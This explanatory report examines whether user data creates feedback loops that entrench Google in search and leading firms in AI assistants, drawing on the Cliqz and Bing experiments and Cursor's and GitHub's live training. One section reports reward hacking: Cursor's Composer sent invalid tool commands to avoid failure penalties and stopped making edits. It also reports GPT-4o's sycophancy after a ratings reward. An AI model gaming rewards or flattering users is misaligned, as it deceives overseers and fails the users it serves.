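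The 74% applies to a small search engine. Klein and colleagues counted queries that users of Cliqz's software made on any search engine. A query that appeared once a week in that small group might appear thousands of times a week on Google. In the much larger logs that He and colleagues studied, popular queries made up most searches, and more data would have noticeably improved the results of perhaps 15% of searches. As a search engine grows, a smaller share of its searches is rare enough for extra data to matter much.

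### Problems with the Cliqz experiment

Klein and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because a firm with less data would also have a worse algorithm, and the experiment left the algorithm unchanged. For rare queries, however, the experiment probably overstates how much Cliqz would lose with half as much data, because Cliqz rounded the reduced click counts down. A page with a single click lost it even when Cliqz kept 90% of the data, whereas a search engine with half as many users would keep about half of these single clicks. In an illustration in the paper's supplement, seven results have 15 clicks between them, and keeping "half" of the data leaves only four.

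Some of Google's lead on rare queries also comes from cases where Cliqz returned no results, which counted as a rating of 1. Among queries for which Cliqz returned results at every level of data, Google's lead on the rarest falls from 1.00 to 0.49. These queries are probably easier, so 0.49 may understate the gap.

The experiment also only removed data, so it doesn't show how much additional data would improve results. Ratings were still rising at 100%, which suggests that more data would help. Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could have matched Google with Google's data, since Google also had a different algorithm and index.

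### Learning from similar queries

Both search engines that He and colleagues studied gave excellent results for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", even though, as far as the researchers could tell, no one had typed that query before. The engines already had data from many searches for restaurants, for Pasadena and for Ethiopian food.

To measure this kind of help, they grouped web pages that people reached through similar queries. About 1.1 billion different queries expressed only about 118 million aims. They then repeated their study of new queries, this time also counting searches for related queries. A thousand related searches was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the click-through rate, though the margin of error puts the rise anywhere from almost zero to 4.5 points.

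Even when nobody has typed a query before, a search engine may have thousands of useful clicks on related queries, which makes a shortage of data less serious than it looks. But when He and colleagues artificially limited the data, they found far fewer links between queries. A small search engine therefore has fewer clicks on each query and fewer ways to connect it to others.

### Does it help to know who clicked?

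Clicks may be more informative if the search engine knows something about the people who made them. Suppose half of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and half want the animal. From the clicks alone, a search engine can learn only that both kinds of page are popular. If it also has users' personal histories, it can learn that people who often read about cars want the car, and favor pages about the car when similar users search.

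Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found evidence that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster if Yahoo had more data on those people's earlier searches. Data on individual users' histories can therefore strengthen the network effect that comes from learning across users. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they conclude that studies which ignore this interaction may underestimate the advantage of scale. The study uses Yahoo's ordinary records rather than an experiment, so keywords with more data may also differ in other ways.

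Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, were more sceptical. They studied the effects of changes in how long search engines kept identifiable search records. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to three in 2008 and raised it to 18 in 2011, while Bing cut it from 18 months to six in 2010. If the cuts had made results worse, more people would have had to search again, so Chiou and Tucker measured how often British users went to a search site after a search, using search engines that hadn't changed their policies as a comparison.

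None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect. The most precise estimate, for the two months around Bing's cut, rules out an increase of more than about 0.03 percentage points in the share of visits going on to each search site, which averaged 0.85%. The estimates for Yahoo are much less precise. Over six months, its cut could have raised that share by as much as 0.28 points, or about a third of the average.

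The bigger problem is that the policies mainly removed details that could identify users, such as the internet address attached to each query. A search engine can delete those and still keep a count of how often people clicked each result, which is the kind of data Cliqz lost in the experiment. The study is therefore weak evidence about click data in general, though it suggests that old personal histories add little. That is compatible with the other Yahoo study if a few months of history contain most of the information a search engine can use.

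Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure could miss subtle changes in quality and that neither firm was the market leader. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.

### Losing the leader's suggestions

A small firm may be able to use a larger one's data without collecting it. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese app that suggested searches as people typed. The app mixed its own suggestions with some bought from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days in 2021, the company removed the search engine's suggestions for a random half of 2.4 million users.

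Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. They also used the search button 5.7% more, presumably because the suggestions were less useful. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so the change would have reduced clicks on the top result by a little under 1%.

The loss shrank over time. It was between 8% and 9% in the first three weeks, but estimates that included the later weeks were about half as large. A likely reason is that the app learned more from its own users once it stopped relying on the leader. The company updated the suggestions for each half of the users with data from that half only, and the loss was smaller for queries that people had searched for more often. So a firm that borrows a leader's suggestions gets a better product immediately but may learn more slowly. A new firm would have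 much less data to learn from than this app, which had about 100 million monthly users.

The company received finished suggestions, so the 4.6% reflects both the leader's data and its algorithm, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A rival that received only raw click data might gain less, or it might gain more if it had a good algorithm of its own.

### The argument from diminishing returns

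Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, and several others think data feedback loops are weak, mainly because additional data brings diminishing returns. Even 1% of the search market is billions of searches a year. They argue that any serious competitor therefore already has enough data, and that the remaining differences in quality come from better engineering. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker add that the history of online business gives little reason to think a large store of data can protect a firm from a better product.

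Evidence from outside search supports part of this. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues examined Amazon's sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). In theory, forecast errors should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is how many periods a product has been on sale. Forecasts did improve as a product spent longer on sale, but by less and less, and adding more products to a category made almost no difference. In an earlier draft, they also found that Amazon's forecasts had improved for reasons other than the amount of data, such as better models. The study covers one very large firm, so it can't show how well a smaller rival would forecast.

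The Amazon result also points to the main weakness in the argument. Amazon has a great deal of sales data, but little of it is about products it has just started selling. Similarly, a map service with a million drivers has little data on a quiet mountain road, and a search engine has little on rare queries.

Suppose the loss from errors on a query is 1/n after n clicks, and the leader has a hundred times as many clicks as its rival on every query. The leader's advantage is then about 0.0001 on a query where the rival has 10,000 clicks, and 0.99 on one where the rival has a single click. Popular queries account for most clicks, so an average over all clicks would make the leader's extra data look almost worthless. Additional clicks eventually stop helping much on rare queries too, but a small search engine may never get enough clicks to reach that point.

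This reply has limits too, because even the leader has no past clicks on a query that nobody types twice. Chiou and Tucker cite a 2008 Google figure that 20% of its daily searches were ones it hadn't received in the previous 90 days, and suggest that this may be why old data help so little. The leader's advantage should be greatest for queries that are rare on a small search engine but fairly common on a large one. It should also shrink as a rival grows, which fits the estimate in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

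Google's history seems to support the sceptics' view, since it overtook Yahoo without starting from a larger store of clicks. Klein and colleagues answer that the market was different then. Yahoo sorted websites by hand, and Google's original algorithm ranked pages by the links between them. Google began learning from clicks only in 2001, and they argue that this change made user data so important to later competitors.

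They also point to Bing, which added ChatGPT in February 2023. They consider this a very large improvement to Bing's algorithm, yet market shares had barely changed by September 2024. They take this as a sign that data matter more than algorithms. The inference is weak, because shares would also have stayed the same if most people never tried the new Bing.

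## Whether better results win users

A data feedback loop works only if people move to the better product. Google has about 90% of the web search market worldwide, even though search is free and a rival is one click away. Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States in spring 2024 to find out why, then estimated how much of Google's position comes from its data.

### Paying people to try Bing

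In the experiment, 2,354 desktop computer users from an online survey panel installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met its conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of these used Google. A small control group of Google users carried on as before, and the rest were randomly assigned to one of three groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
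|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Changed default | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | Those who complied still did 46% of their searches on Bing two months later |
| Paid trial | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 33% of those who switched kept Bing |

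People in the active-choice and paid-trial groups all chose freely with the same help, but those in the paid trial had used Bing first. The 33% leaves out people who refused the money, who probably liked Google more. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, and the difference is still large. In the last week, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid-trial group and 2.5% in the active-choice group.

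The payments also show that many people hardly care which search engine they use, while a sizeable minority care a lot. During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% with an offer of $1, 64% with $10, and still only 74% with $25.

### Defaults, inattention and mistaken beliefs

Google's share could be high because its results are better, because people never change their default, or because they underestimate Bing. Among people who stayed with Bing after their default was switched to it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Among those who kept Bing after being paid to try it, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

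Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of users' choices to these results. In it, changing the default costs people almost nothing once they think about it, but 34% never think about it. Everyone else picks the search engine they believe is better. For users of Chrome, whose default is Google, the model gives Bing these shares:

| | People can ignore the choice | Everyone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
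| Current beliefs about Bing | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Correct beliefs about Bing | 11.8% | 18.0% |

If Chrome users knew how good Bing was, 18% would prefer it. But only 66% of them ever reconsider their default, so correcting users' beliefs alone would give Bing a share of about 12% (0.66 × 18%). Making everyone choose a search engine has little effect by itself, because most people would pick Google anyway.

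The change in beliefs is worth only about 21 cents. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use it for two weeks, compared with $2.99 afterward. This small difference matters because so many people are close to indifferent.

Bing is the default search engine in Microsoft's Edge browser, so inattention lowers Google's share there. If every Edge user had to choose a search engine, Google's share among them would rise from 22% to 34%. Across both browsers, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs together would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three quarters of the market.

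According to the California Lawyers Association's summary of the Google monopoly ruling, default contracts mattered because they gave Google a massive advantage in scale. The experiment suggests that they matter mainly because they keep people from trying Bing. That advantage comes from reputation and would exist even if search engines learned nothing from their users.

"Mistaken beliefs" may not be quite the right description, however, because 57% of the people who kept Bing after the paid trial said they had got used to it. If people get into the habit of using Bing and lose the habit of using Google, removing all the frictions would raise Bing's share to only 20%. If two weeks taught people just half of what they would eventually learn about Bing, its share would be 30%.

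The explanation also affects which remedies look attractive. Making Bing the default on both browsers would give it half the market but cost the average user about $73 a year, because inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would keep using Bing. If Bing were the default for two weeks and people then had to choose, it would get about 26% of the market, and users would be no worse off on average. In the version where people lose their old habit, this policy would cost them $2.30 a year.

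### Turning the results upside down

To test how users respond to a change in quality, the researchers also made Bing's results worse for half of the Google users offered $10, without telling them. The extension reversed the order of the ordinary links on each of Bing's result pages.

The reversal cut the click-through rate for the top link from about 24% to 8%. Two weeks with normal Bing had improved people's opinion of its links, and the reversal more than cancelled this improvement. Google users had apparently expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as links in reverse order.

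But the reversal reduced Bing's later market share by only 3.4 percentage points among those who had accepted the offer, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 2.

Google also found in an internal study that it could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since customers with good alternatives would leave. But Allcott and colleagues' participants had an alternative. They already knew Google, had just used Bing for two weeks, and had help setting whichever they preferred. Their weak response suggests that many people don't care much about moderate differences in search quality.

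The reversal may understate the effect of a real loss of quality, because the best links were still on the page. People scrolled down to find them, and clicks on all ordinary links together fell by only 7.5 points, about half the fall for the top link. A search engine that lacks data on a rare query may not find the right page at all, which could annoy users much more.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

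Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate the effect of data on quality. They took 43,991 queries that nobody had typed into Bing for a year and followed them through the next year, about 12 million searches in all.

The people who type a new query may change over time, which was a weakness of the earlier study by He and colleagues. Click rates in Bing's logs did tend to drift downwards for reasons unrelated to the results.

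The researchers therefore counted only changes in the click rate that came from a change in the top link. Suppose Bing first shows page A at the top for a query, then learns to show page B there. If people typically click A 20% of the time and B 30%, this counts as a gain of 10 percentage points, regardless of any general drift in click rates. The method assumes that extra data can raise the click rate only by changing which links people see and in what order.

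They then fitted a learning curve for the click rate after n searches:

click rate = a + b × (n^(1 − t) − 1)/(1 − t).

Here a is the query's starting click rate, b is the value of data and t controls how fast the returns shrink. If t were 1, the click rate would rise with the logarithm of n. The estimates are t = 0.95, which is very close to 1, and b = 0.0056. Going from 10 to 100 searches adds about 1.6 points to the click rate, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 1.8, although the second step takes ten times as many searches.

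The estimate is similar to earlier ones. The curve rises by 1.5 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with about 2 points in the study by He and colleagues.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, assuming Google has about 4.3 times as much data as Bing. The court's comparison of the two firms' data in the Google case implies a ratio of about 16. At that ratio, the same curve relating data to click rate gives a gain of about 2.5 percentage points, so Google's data would improve Bing's click rate only modestly even if the gap in data were much larger.

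### Closing the loop

The model now has two relationships. Bing's market share depends on its quality, and its quality depends on its market share through the data. Allcott and colleagues look for a share that satisfies both. A rough calculation with their estimates shows why the feedback is small:

1. Removing the frictions raises Bing's share from 11.1% to 24.2%, so it collects about 2.2 times as much data.
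2. On the learning curve, this raises its click rate by about 0.7 points.
3. In the experiment, a fall of 15.3 points in the click rate for the top link cost Bing 3.4 points of market share, or 0.22 for each point. A gain of 0.7 points therefore wins about 0.15 points of share.

The full model produces almost the same result, a final share of 24.3%. An initial gain of 13.1 points adds only slightly more than 0.1 points through better data, so the feedback strength is about 0.01. In the simplest duopoly, feedback this weak would increase the effect of a quality lead by only 1%.

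Aridor and colleagues warned that small differences in quality might move many users. But for feedback strength to reach even 0.5 here, each extra point of click rate would have to add almost 10 points of market share, more than 40 times the measured response. Their simulated users, who always moved to the firm with the slightly better reputation, poorly describe people choosing between Google and Bing.

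The feedback would be even weaker in today's market, because most Google users never try Bing and so wouldn't notice if it improved. In the model, when Bing gets the benefit of everyone's data and nothing else changes, Google's share stays at 88.9%.

The result is specific to a search engine of Bing's size. On a nearly logarithmic curve, each doubling of a firm's data improves quality by about the same amount, and a small firm needs far fewer new users to double its data. If a search engine with 1% of the market had the same curve and its users responded similarly, its feedback strength would be about 0.12, roughly ten times Bing's but still too weak to tip a market.

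### How reliable is the small estimate?

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, mainly because the estimate from Bing's logs relies on strong assumptions. How users respond is even less certain, because the estimated effect changes sign and is hard to distinguish from zero. Among Chrome users offered $10, reversing the order of Bing's links lowered Bing's later share from 20.6% to 15.8% when the extension left Bing's ads alone. When the extension also removed the ads, the reversal raised Bing's share from 14.6% to 16.9%. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American computer users, the estimate implied that people slightly preferred the reversed results.

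The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with the strongest response their main estimate allows. Removing the frictions then gives Bing 24.7% instead of 24.3%, which implies a feedback strength of about 0.04. The exact figure is doubtful, but the loop could be strong between these two firms on desktop computers only if the experiment were badly misleading.

The experiment leaves out phones, where the results could be different. The Department of Justice argued in the Google case that defaults strongly affect search behaviour, particularly on mobile devices. If switching is harder on a phone, better results should win even fewer users there. That would weaken the feedback from data and make Google's defaults more valuable.

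The average click rate may also hide what happens to rare queries. In one year, about 39% of Bing's searches were for queries that people typed fewer than 100 times. The researchers used one curve for all queries, and on that curve 4.3 times as much data adds about 1.0 point for a query with 10 past searches and 1.6 points for one with 100,000. In the Cliqz experiment, by contrast, the rarest queries gained most. The curve comes from new queries with fewer than 3,000 searches each, so its predictions for popular queries are extrapolations. It may overstate popular queries' share of the gain and understate that of rare ones.

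A small effect doesn't build up over the years as the loop repeats, because each round is only about a hundredth of the one before. But the leader's advantage may last, depending on how quality improves with data. Under the σ²/n formula for learning an average, the advantage disappears as both firms collect more data. On a logarithmic curve, it depends on the ratio between their data, so a firm with four times as much keeps about the same lead however much both collect.

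Slower effects outside Allcott and colleagues' model are harder to rule out. People may need more than two weeks of bad results before they give up on a search engine, and firms may invest less when they have few users to gain. Hovenkamp's *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (2024) concludes that defaults covering a large share of users suppress entry and investment by a dominant firm's rivals. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, user data make innovation cheaper, which can turn a small lead into a monopoly. Allcott and colleagues hold everything about the search engines fixed except the effect of data on the click rate, so their results don't test either mechanism.

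The researchers have links to both Microsoft and Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers say that Microsoft had no right to review the paper. The findings don't clearly favour either company, because the evidence that people underestimate Bing suits Microsoft and the evidence that Google's data make little difference suits Google.

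### Why Cliqz and Bing can both be right

Cliqz's results got much worse when it lost data, and with very little data it often returned no results at all. Bing would apparently gain little from more data, because it already has enough to return reasonable results for most searches. More data would mainly improve the order of those results.

The studies also measured different things. Raters in the Cliqz experiment judged the top five results, so they would notice if a useful page was missing. The Bing estimate is based on clicks on the top link, which could miss some of that difference. The raters also had to score the results they were shown, while ordinary users can ignore a better search engine for years.

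Klein and colleagues conclude from the Cliqz experiment that making large search engines share data is necessary to increase competition, but probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues' results support the claim that sharing is not sufficient, since better results attract few people who never see them. But sharing looks unnecessary for Bing, which could more than double its share without Google's data if people knew how good it was and thought about their choice. It is more plausible that a search engine as small as Cliqz would need shared data. Most of its users' searches were for the rarer queries that it answered worst, so persuading more people to try it could have confirmed their low expectations.

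## Usage data in chatbots and coding assistants

The weak loop between Google and Bing isn't conclusive evidence about AI assistants, because their users supply a different kind of data. Someone who clicks the third search result has usually seen the first two, so the click indicates a preference among several options. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the person asking may not know whether it is right. Few people type exactly the same prompt, so counting reactions to each prompt, as search engines do with clicks, would achieve little. Developers have to change the model itself and hope that what it learns from one conversation improves its answers to other people.

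| What a user does | What the developer can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Whether the user liked the answer | People may like a bad answer |
| Accepts or rejects a code suggestion | Whether it looked useful at that moment | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Keeps the code, or complains about it | Whether the work held up | The feedback arrives later |
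| Carries on a conversation | What people want and where answers fail | Nothing marks an answer as good or bad |

### Whose conversations can companies use?

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

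Businesses usually get different terms than individuals do. The table below compares the terms of three services, based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes the coding assistant Copilot.

| Service | Individuals | Businesses |
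|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out | No training by default |
| Claude (Anthropic) | They choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions | Outside this policy |
| GitHub Copilot | From 24 April 2026, GitHub trains on their data unless they opt out | No training |

Market share is a poor measure of how much data an AI company can learn from, because a company could sign up thousands of businesses without gaining any conversations to train on. Some businesses do volunteer their data, for example through a programme that lets organisations share coding sessions with Anthropic.

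The terms show that companies want the data, but not how much it helps. OpenAI says that further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, but gives no figures. Makers of coding assistants have published more.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' responses. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. The process works like this:

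1. Users get the current model, which varies its suggestions somewhat at random.
2. Cursor records which suggestions they accept and reject.
3. It adjusts the model so that suggestions like the accepted ones become more likely.
4. It releases the new version and starts again, 1.5 to 2 hours after the last release.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

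0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns most by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 38% of them, which is still about 30. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

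These figures compare a model that learns from users in this way with one that doesn't. They don't show how much better the model would be with twice as many users, which is what matters for a data feedback loop.

The reward formula suggests that much of the gain needs little data. If the true acceptance rate in some situation is 40%, about 43 responses are enough to be fairly sure that it's above 25%, but if the true rate is 26%, it takes about 7,700. The expected reward from making the suggestion is 0.15 at the 40% rate and only 0.01 at the 26% rate, so the additional data mostly settle cases that add little reward. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and a rival with a thousandth of that traffic could quickly find the high-reward cases in common situations. In a rarely used programming language, even 43 responses might take a long time to collect, much as a small search engine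 lacks clicks on rare queries.

Data also go out of date unusually fast here. The calculation in step 3 requires responses to the current model's suggestions, so last month's responses are of little use for the next update, although the improvements they brought remain in the model. A rival could start learning this way without any old data, but only if it had enough users today. Other kinds of training can use older data. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users allow training on them, and otherwise for 30 days.

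### Similar gains without customers' data

GitHub makes a similar product, called next edit suggestions, and at first trained it mostly without its customers' data. Its first attempt used finished code changes that its own programmers had submitted for review. The resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model, because finished changes don't show how people edit or when they don't want a suggestion.

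GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and found that a small, carefully chosen dataset worked better than a larger, less selective one. It later used a large AI model to grade suggestions and added synthetic data from larger models. The November 2025 version compares with Cursor's as follows.

| | Cursor | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of feedback | Customers | Volunteers and an AI grader |
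| Change in suggestions shown | −21% | −24.5% |
| Change in acceptance rate | +28% | +26.5% |

The figures show that a company can make a large improvement without training on its customers' responses, but not that the two methods work equally well, because each company compared its new model with its own previous one.

GitHub still needed usage data from customers to choose between models. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and rejected them all before the November model did well enough in a trial with real users. But such trials need much less data than Cursor collects. To detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%, a company would need about 33,000 suggestions in each group, if the responses were independent.

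GitHub's later decisions suggest that training on real usage data helps improve a coding assistant. After it began training on data from Microsoft employees, acceptance rates rose in several programming languages, and GitHub gave this as a reason to start using individual customers' data too. It didn't say how large the gains were. Microsoft's employees are also a large group of users that a start-up wouldn't have.

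### Feedback on longer tasks

Cursor also uses live usage data to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a trial, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

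These gains are small, but the model had already learned a great deal from training in simulated coding environments. They could add up if the model improved again every few hours. The trial doesn't show whether later rounds help as much as earlier ones.

Scale may matter more for Composer than for Tab. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) for every cycle. Jackson and colleagues also expect users to give feedback less often as tasks get longer. Each piece of feedback will then be more informative, because the user is judging finished work, but a company with few users might wait a long time to collect enough.

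### When users reward the wrong thing

More feedback improves a product only if it measures what users need. GitHub originally trained Copilot's code completions to maximise their acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then changed the target to include how much of the accepted code people kept.

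Composer's training had similar loopholes. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the program that reads files. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

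Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done complain about it. Users do complain when a coding agent stops writing code, but they may not complain about a fault they enjoy.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several rewards, such as those for correct answers and for answers people like. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

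For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 60% of ratings are positive. A flattering answer scores 0.5, but 80% of its ratings are positive. If training adds w times the share of positive ratings, the flattering answer wins when

0.5 + 0.8w > 0.8 + 0.6w,

which means w is above 1.5. More ratings would measure the 60% and the 80% more precisely, but flattery would still win.

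The earlier formula for learning an average can include this problem. If ratings differ from what is good for users by b on average, the expected squared error after n ratings is b² + σ²/n. Ratings from more users shrink only the second term, so the company's estimate approaches a value that is off by b. With b = 0.2 and σ² = 1, the error is 0.05 after 100 ratings and still slightly above 0.04 after a million.

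Ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have caused the problem together, though each looked good separately. So the case shows that using feedback in a new way can make a product worse, but not how much the ratings contributed.

The GPT-4o episode also shows why competition might not correct the error. Users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong. If people choose chatbots by the same first impressions, flattery could win users, whose ratings would then encourage more flattery. OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee,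 goes further in comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* and calls any use of thumbs-up data risky.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and giving more weight to expert judgement. A smaller company could do both without first getting more users.

### An assistant that remembers you

Many assistants now remember facts and preferences from earlier conversations. This is within-user learning, which can make people reluctant to switch.

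*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that an assistant's value to its user grows more than proportionally as its memory of that user deepens, and calls this "Network Effect 2.0". The name is misleading, because an assistant's memory of one user doesn't benefit other users. The claim about growth is also speculative, and Brcic says researchers still need to measure it. Value seems at least as likely to grow less than proportionally, because knowing someone's job and how they like answers written may help in most conversations, while the thousandth fact about them may never come up again.

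The time a user loses by switching assistants depends on how much the old assistant's memory helps and how quickly a new one can catch up. Suppose the memory saves two minutes a day, and a new assistant would take 30 days to learn as much at a steady rate. The user would then lose about 30 minutes in total by switching. If the new assistant were better in other ways and saved an extra minute a day, it would make up for this within a month. But on the first day the user would lose two minutes and gain one, so a short trial could lead them to reject a product they would prefer in the long run.

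Brcic proposes measuring how long people take to become as productive with a new assistant as they were with their old one, and whether they stay longer with an assistant that has a memory. He also wants companies to let users transfer an assistant's memories of them when they switch. Users could do some of this themselves by asking the old assistant to write down what it has learned about them, but the result might leave out preferences that the assistant had never put into words.

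Companies with other popular products may already have user data when they launch a chatbot. King and colleagues found that Google and Meta disclose they may use data from their other services to train models or personalise their chatbots. Google could therefore personalise its assistant from the first day for someone who had used its services for years, while a start-up would have to learn about the same person from conversations.

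A team can also share an assistant's memory. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison about Claude Tag, an assistant that works in a team's chat channel. If one person tells it which problems to investigate, it remembers this for everyone. The assistant becomes more useful to each member as colleagues teach it, which creates a network effect within the team. A person who prefers another assistant may have to persuade the whole team to switch. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could have the same effect on a larger scale. Neither shared memory nor custom versions would improve the product for other companies' staff, so they could keep customers from leaving without tipping the whole market.

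### What can replace user data?

The first premise of the feedback argument is that rivals can't get the data elsewhere. This premise looks weaker for AI assistants than for search, because developers have several substitutes for usage data.

Companies can pay experts to write and grade answers before they have any customers, but experts' time is expensive. After pre-training its models, OpenAI trains them on good answers written by humans or by existing models. At $1 per judgement, the 43 responses in the easy Tab example would cost $43, and the 7,700 in the borderline case $7,700. Cursor gets these judgements free from its users, who also know what they were about to type, while an expert would have to guess.

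A computer can check the results of some tasks. For example, a coding agent can attempt the same problem many times in a simulated environment, and a program can test whether the code works. Users don't have to see the failures, so the developer can explore without driving them away. Jackson and colleagues say this works very well, but that it's much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. A test that checks whether a program runs can't detect that the user wanted a different program.

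Other models can supply data too. GitHub used larger models to create training examples and grade suggestions. Developers can also copy rivals' answers, provided those answers work well for the people they want to serve. In an example from search, the *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites reports that OpenAI, Perplexity, Apple and Meta were customers of SerpApi, a company that automatically collects search results. These results already reflect some of what a search engine has learned from its users' clicks.

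With these substitutes, a company can build a good assistant without many users. They help least in learning when a suggestion interrupts someone, what a vague request means, or whether a long piece of work matches what the user wanted. A company with many users probably has an advantage in those areas, though the published gains from live training on longer tasks are small so far.

### What market shares and model rankings can show

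King and colleagues cite 2025 estimates that the six developers they studied had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, and that ChatGPT alone had more than half. In Britain, ChatGPT received more than a billion queries in June 2025, according to the CMA.

A company with a large market share has more chances to learn from its users, but that learning may not be why it gained the share. OpenAI may have gained users because ChatGPT became popular early, or because the company had more computing power or better researchers. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google had far more user data from search, but ChatGPT still became the most popular chatbot. Data from one product may be of little use for improving another.

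Changes in share are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT lost share in 2025, largely to Gemini. This is evidence against a feedback loop strong enough to overcome every other difference between the companies, but a weaker loop could still have slowed the loss.

Distribution also affects the figures. Perplexity told the CMA that phone makers usually install its app only on particular models and that it can't be the default assistant on a new phone. If Gemini gains users because it comes with their phones, its share will grow even if its answers don't improve.

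Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may never see how most people use it. If usage data were decisive, open-weight models should fall further behind as their closed rivals gained users. But developers of open-weight models may also have less computing power, so a gap in test scores could result from either disadvantage or both.

It is difficult to tell how much Cursor's users contributed to Composer, its coding model. Cursor started from an open-source model and trained it for programming, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the 2026 version, Composer 2.5, outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a coding test when those models used less reasoning. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, versus $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A company can therefore get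 close to the leaders in one field without building a model from scratch. Cursor's users may have helped it catch up, or the open model and simulated tasks may have been enough.

A better test would be to train the same model on different amounts of usage data, much as Cliqz removed clicks from its search engine, and then measure how many customers each version attracted. The results from Cursor and GitHub include neither this comparison nor customer counts. Acceptance rates show that people prefer some suggestions to others, but not that they would switch editors to get them.

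### Economists and regulators disagree

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Mercatus Center, 2025) argues that access to data doesn't currently keep companies out of generative AI, because they can get training data from open sources or buy it. ICLE argued more broadly in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence for network effects from data. The Mercatus argument is convincing for the text a company needs to build its first model, but less so for users' reactions to a product, which don't exist until people use it.

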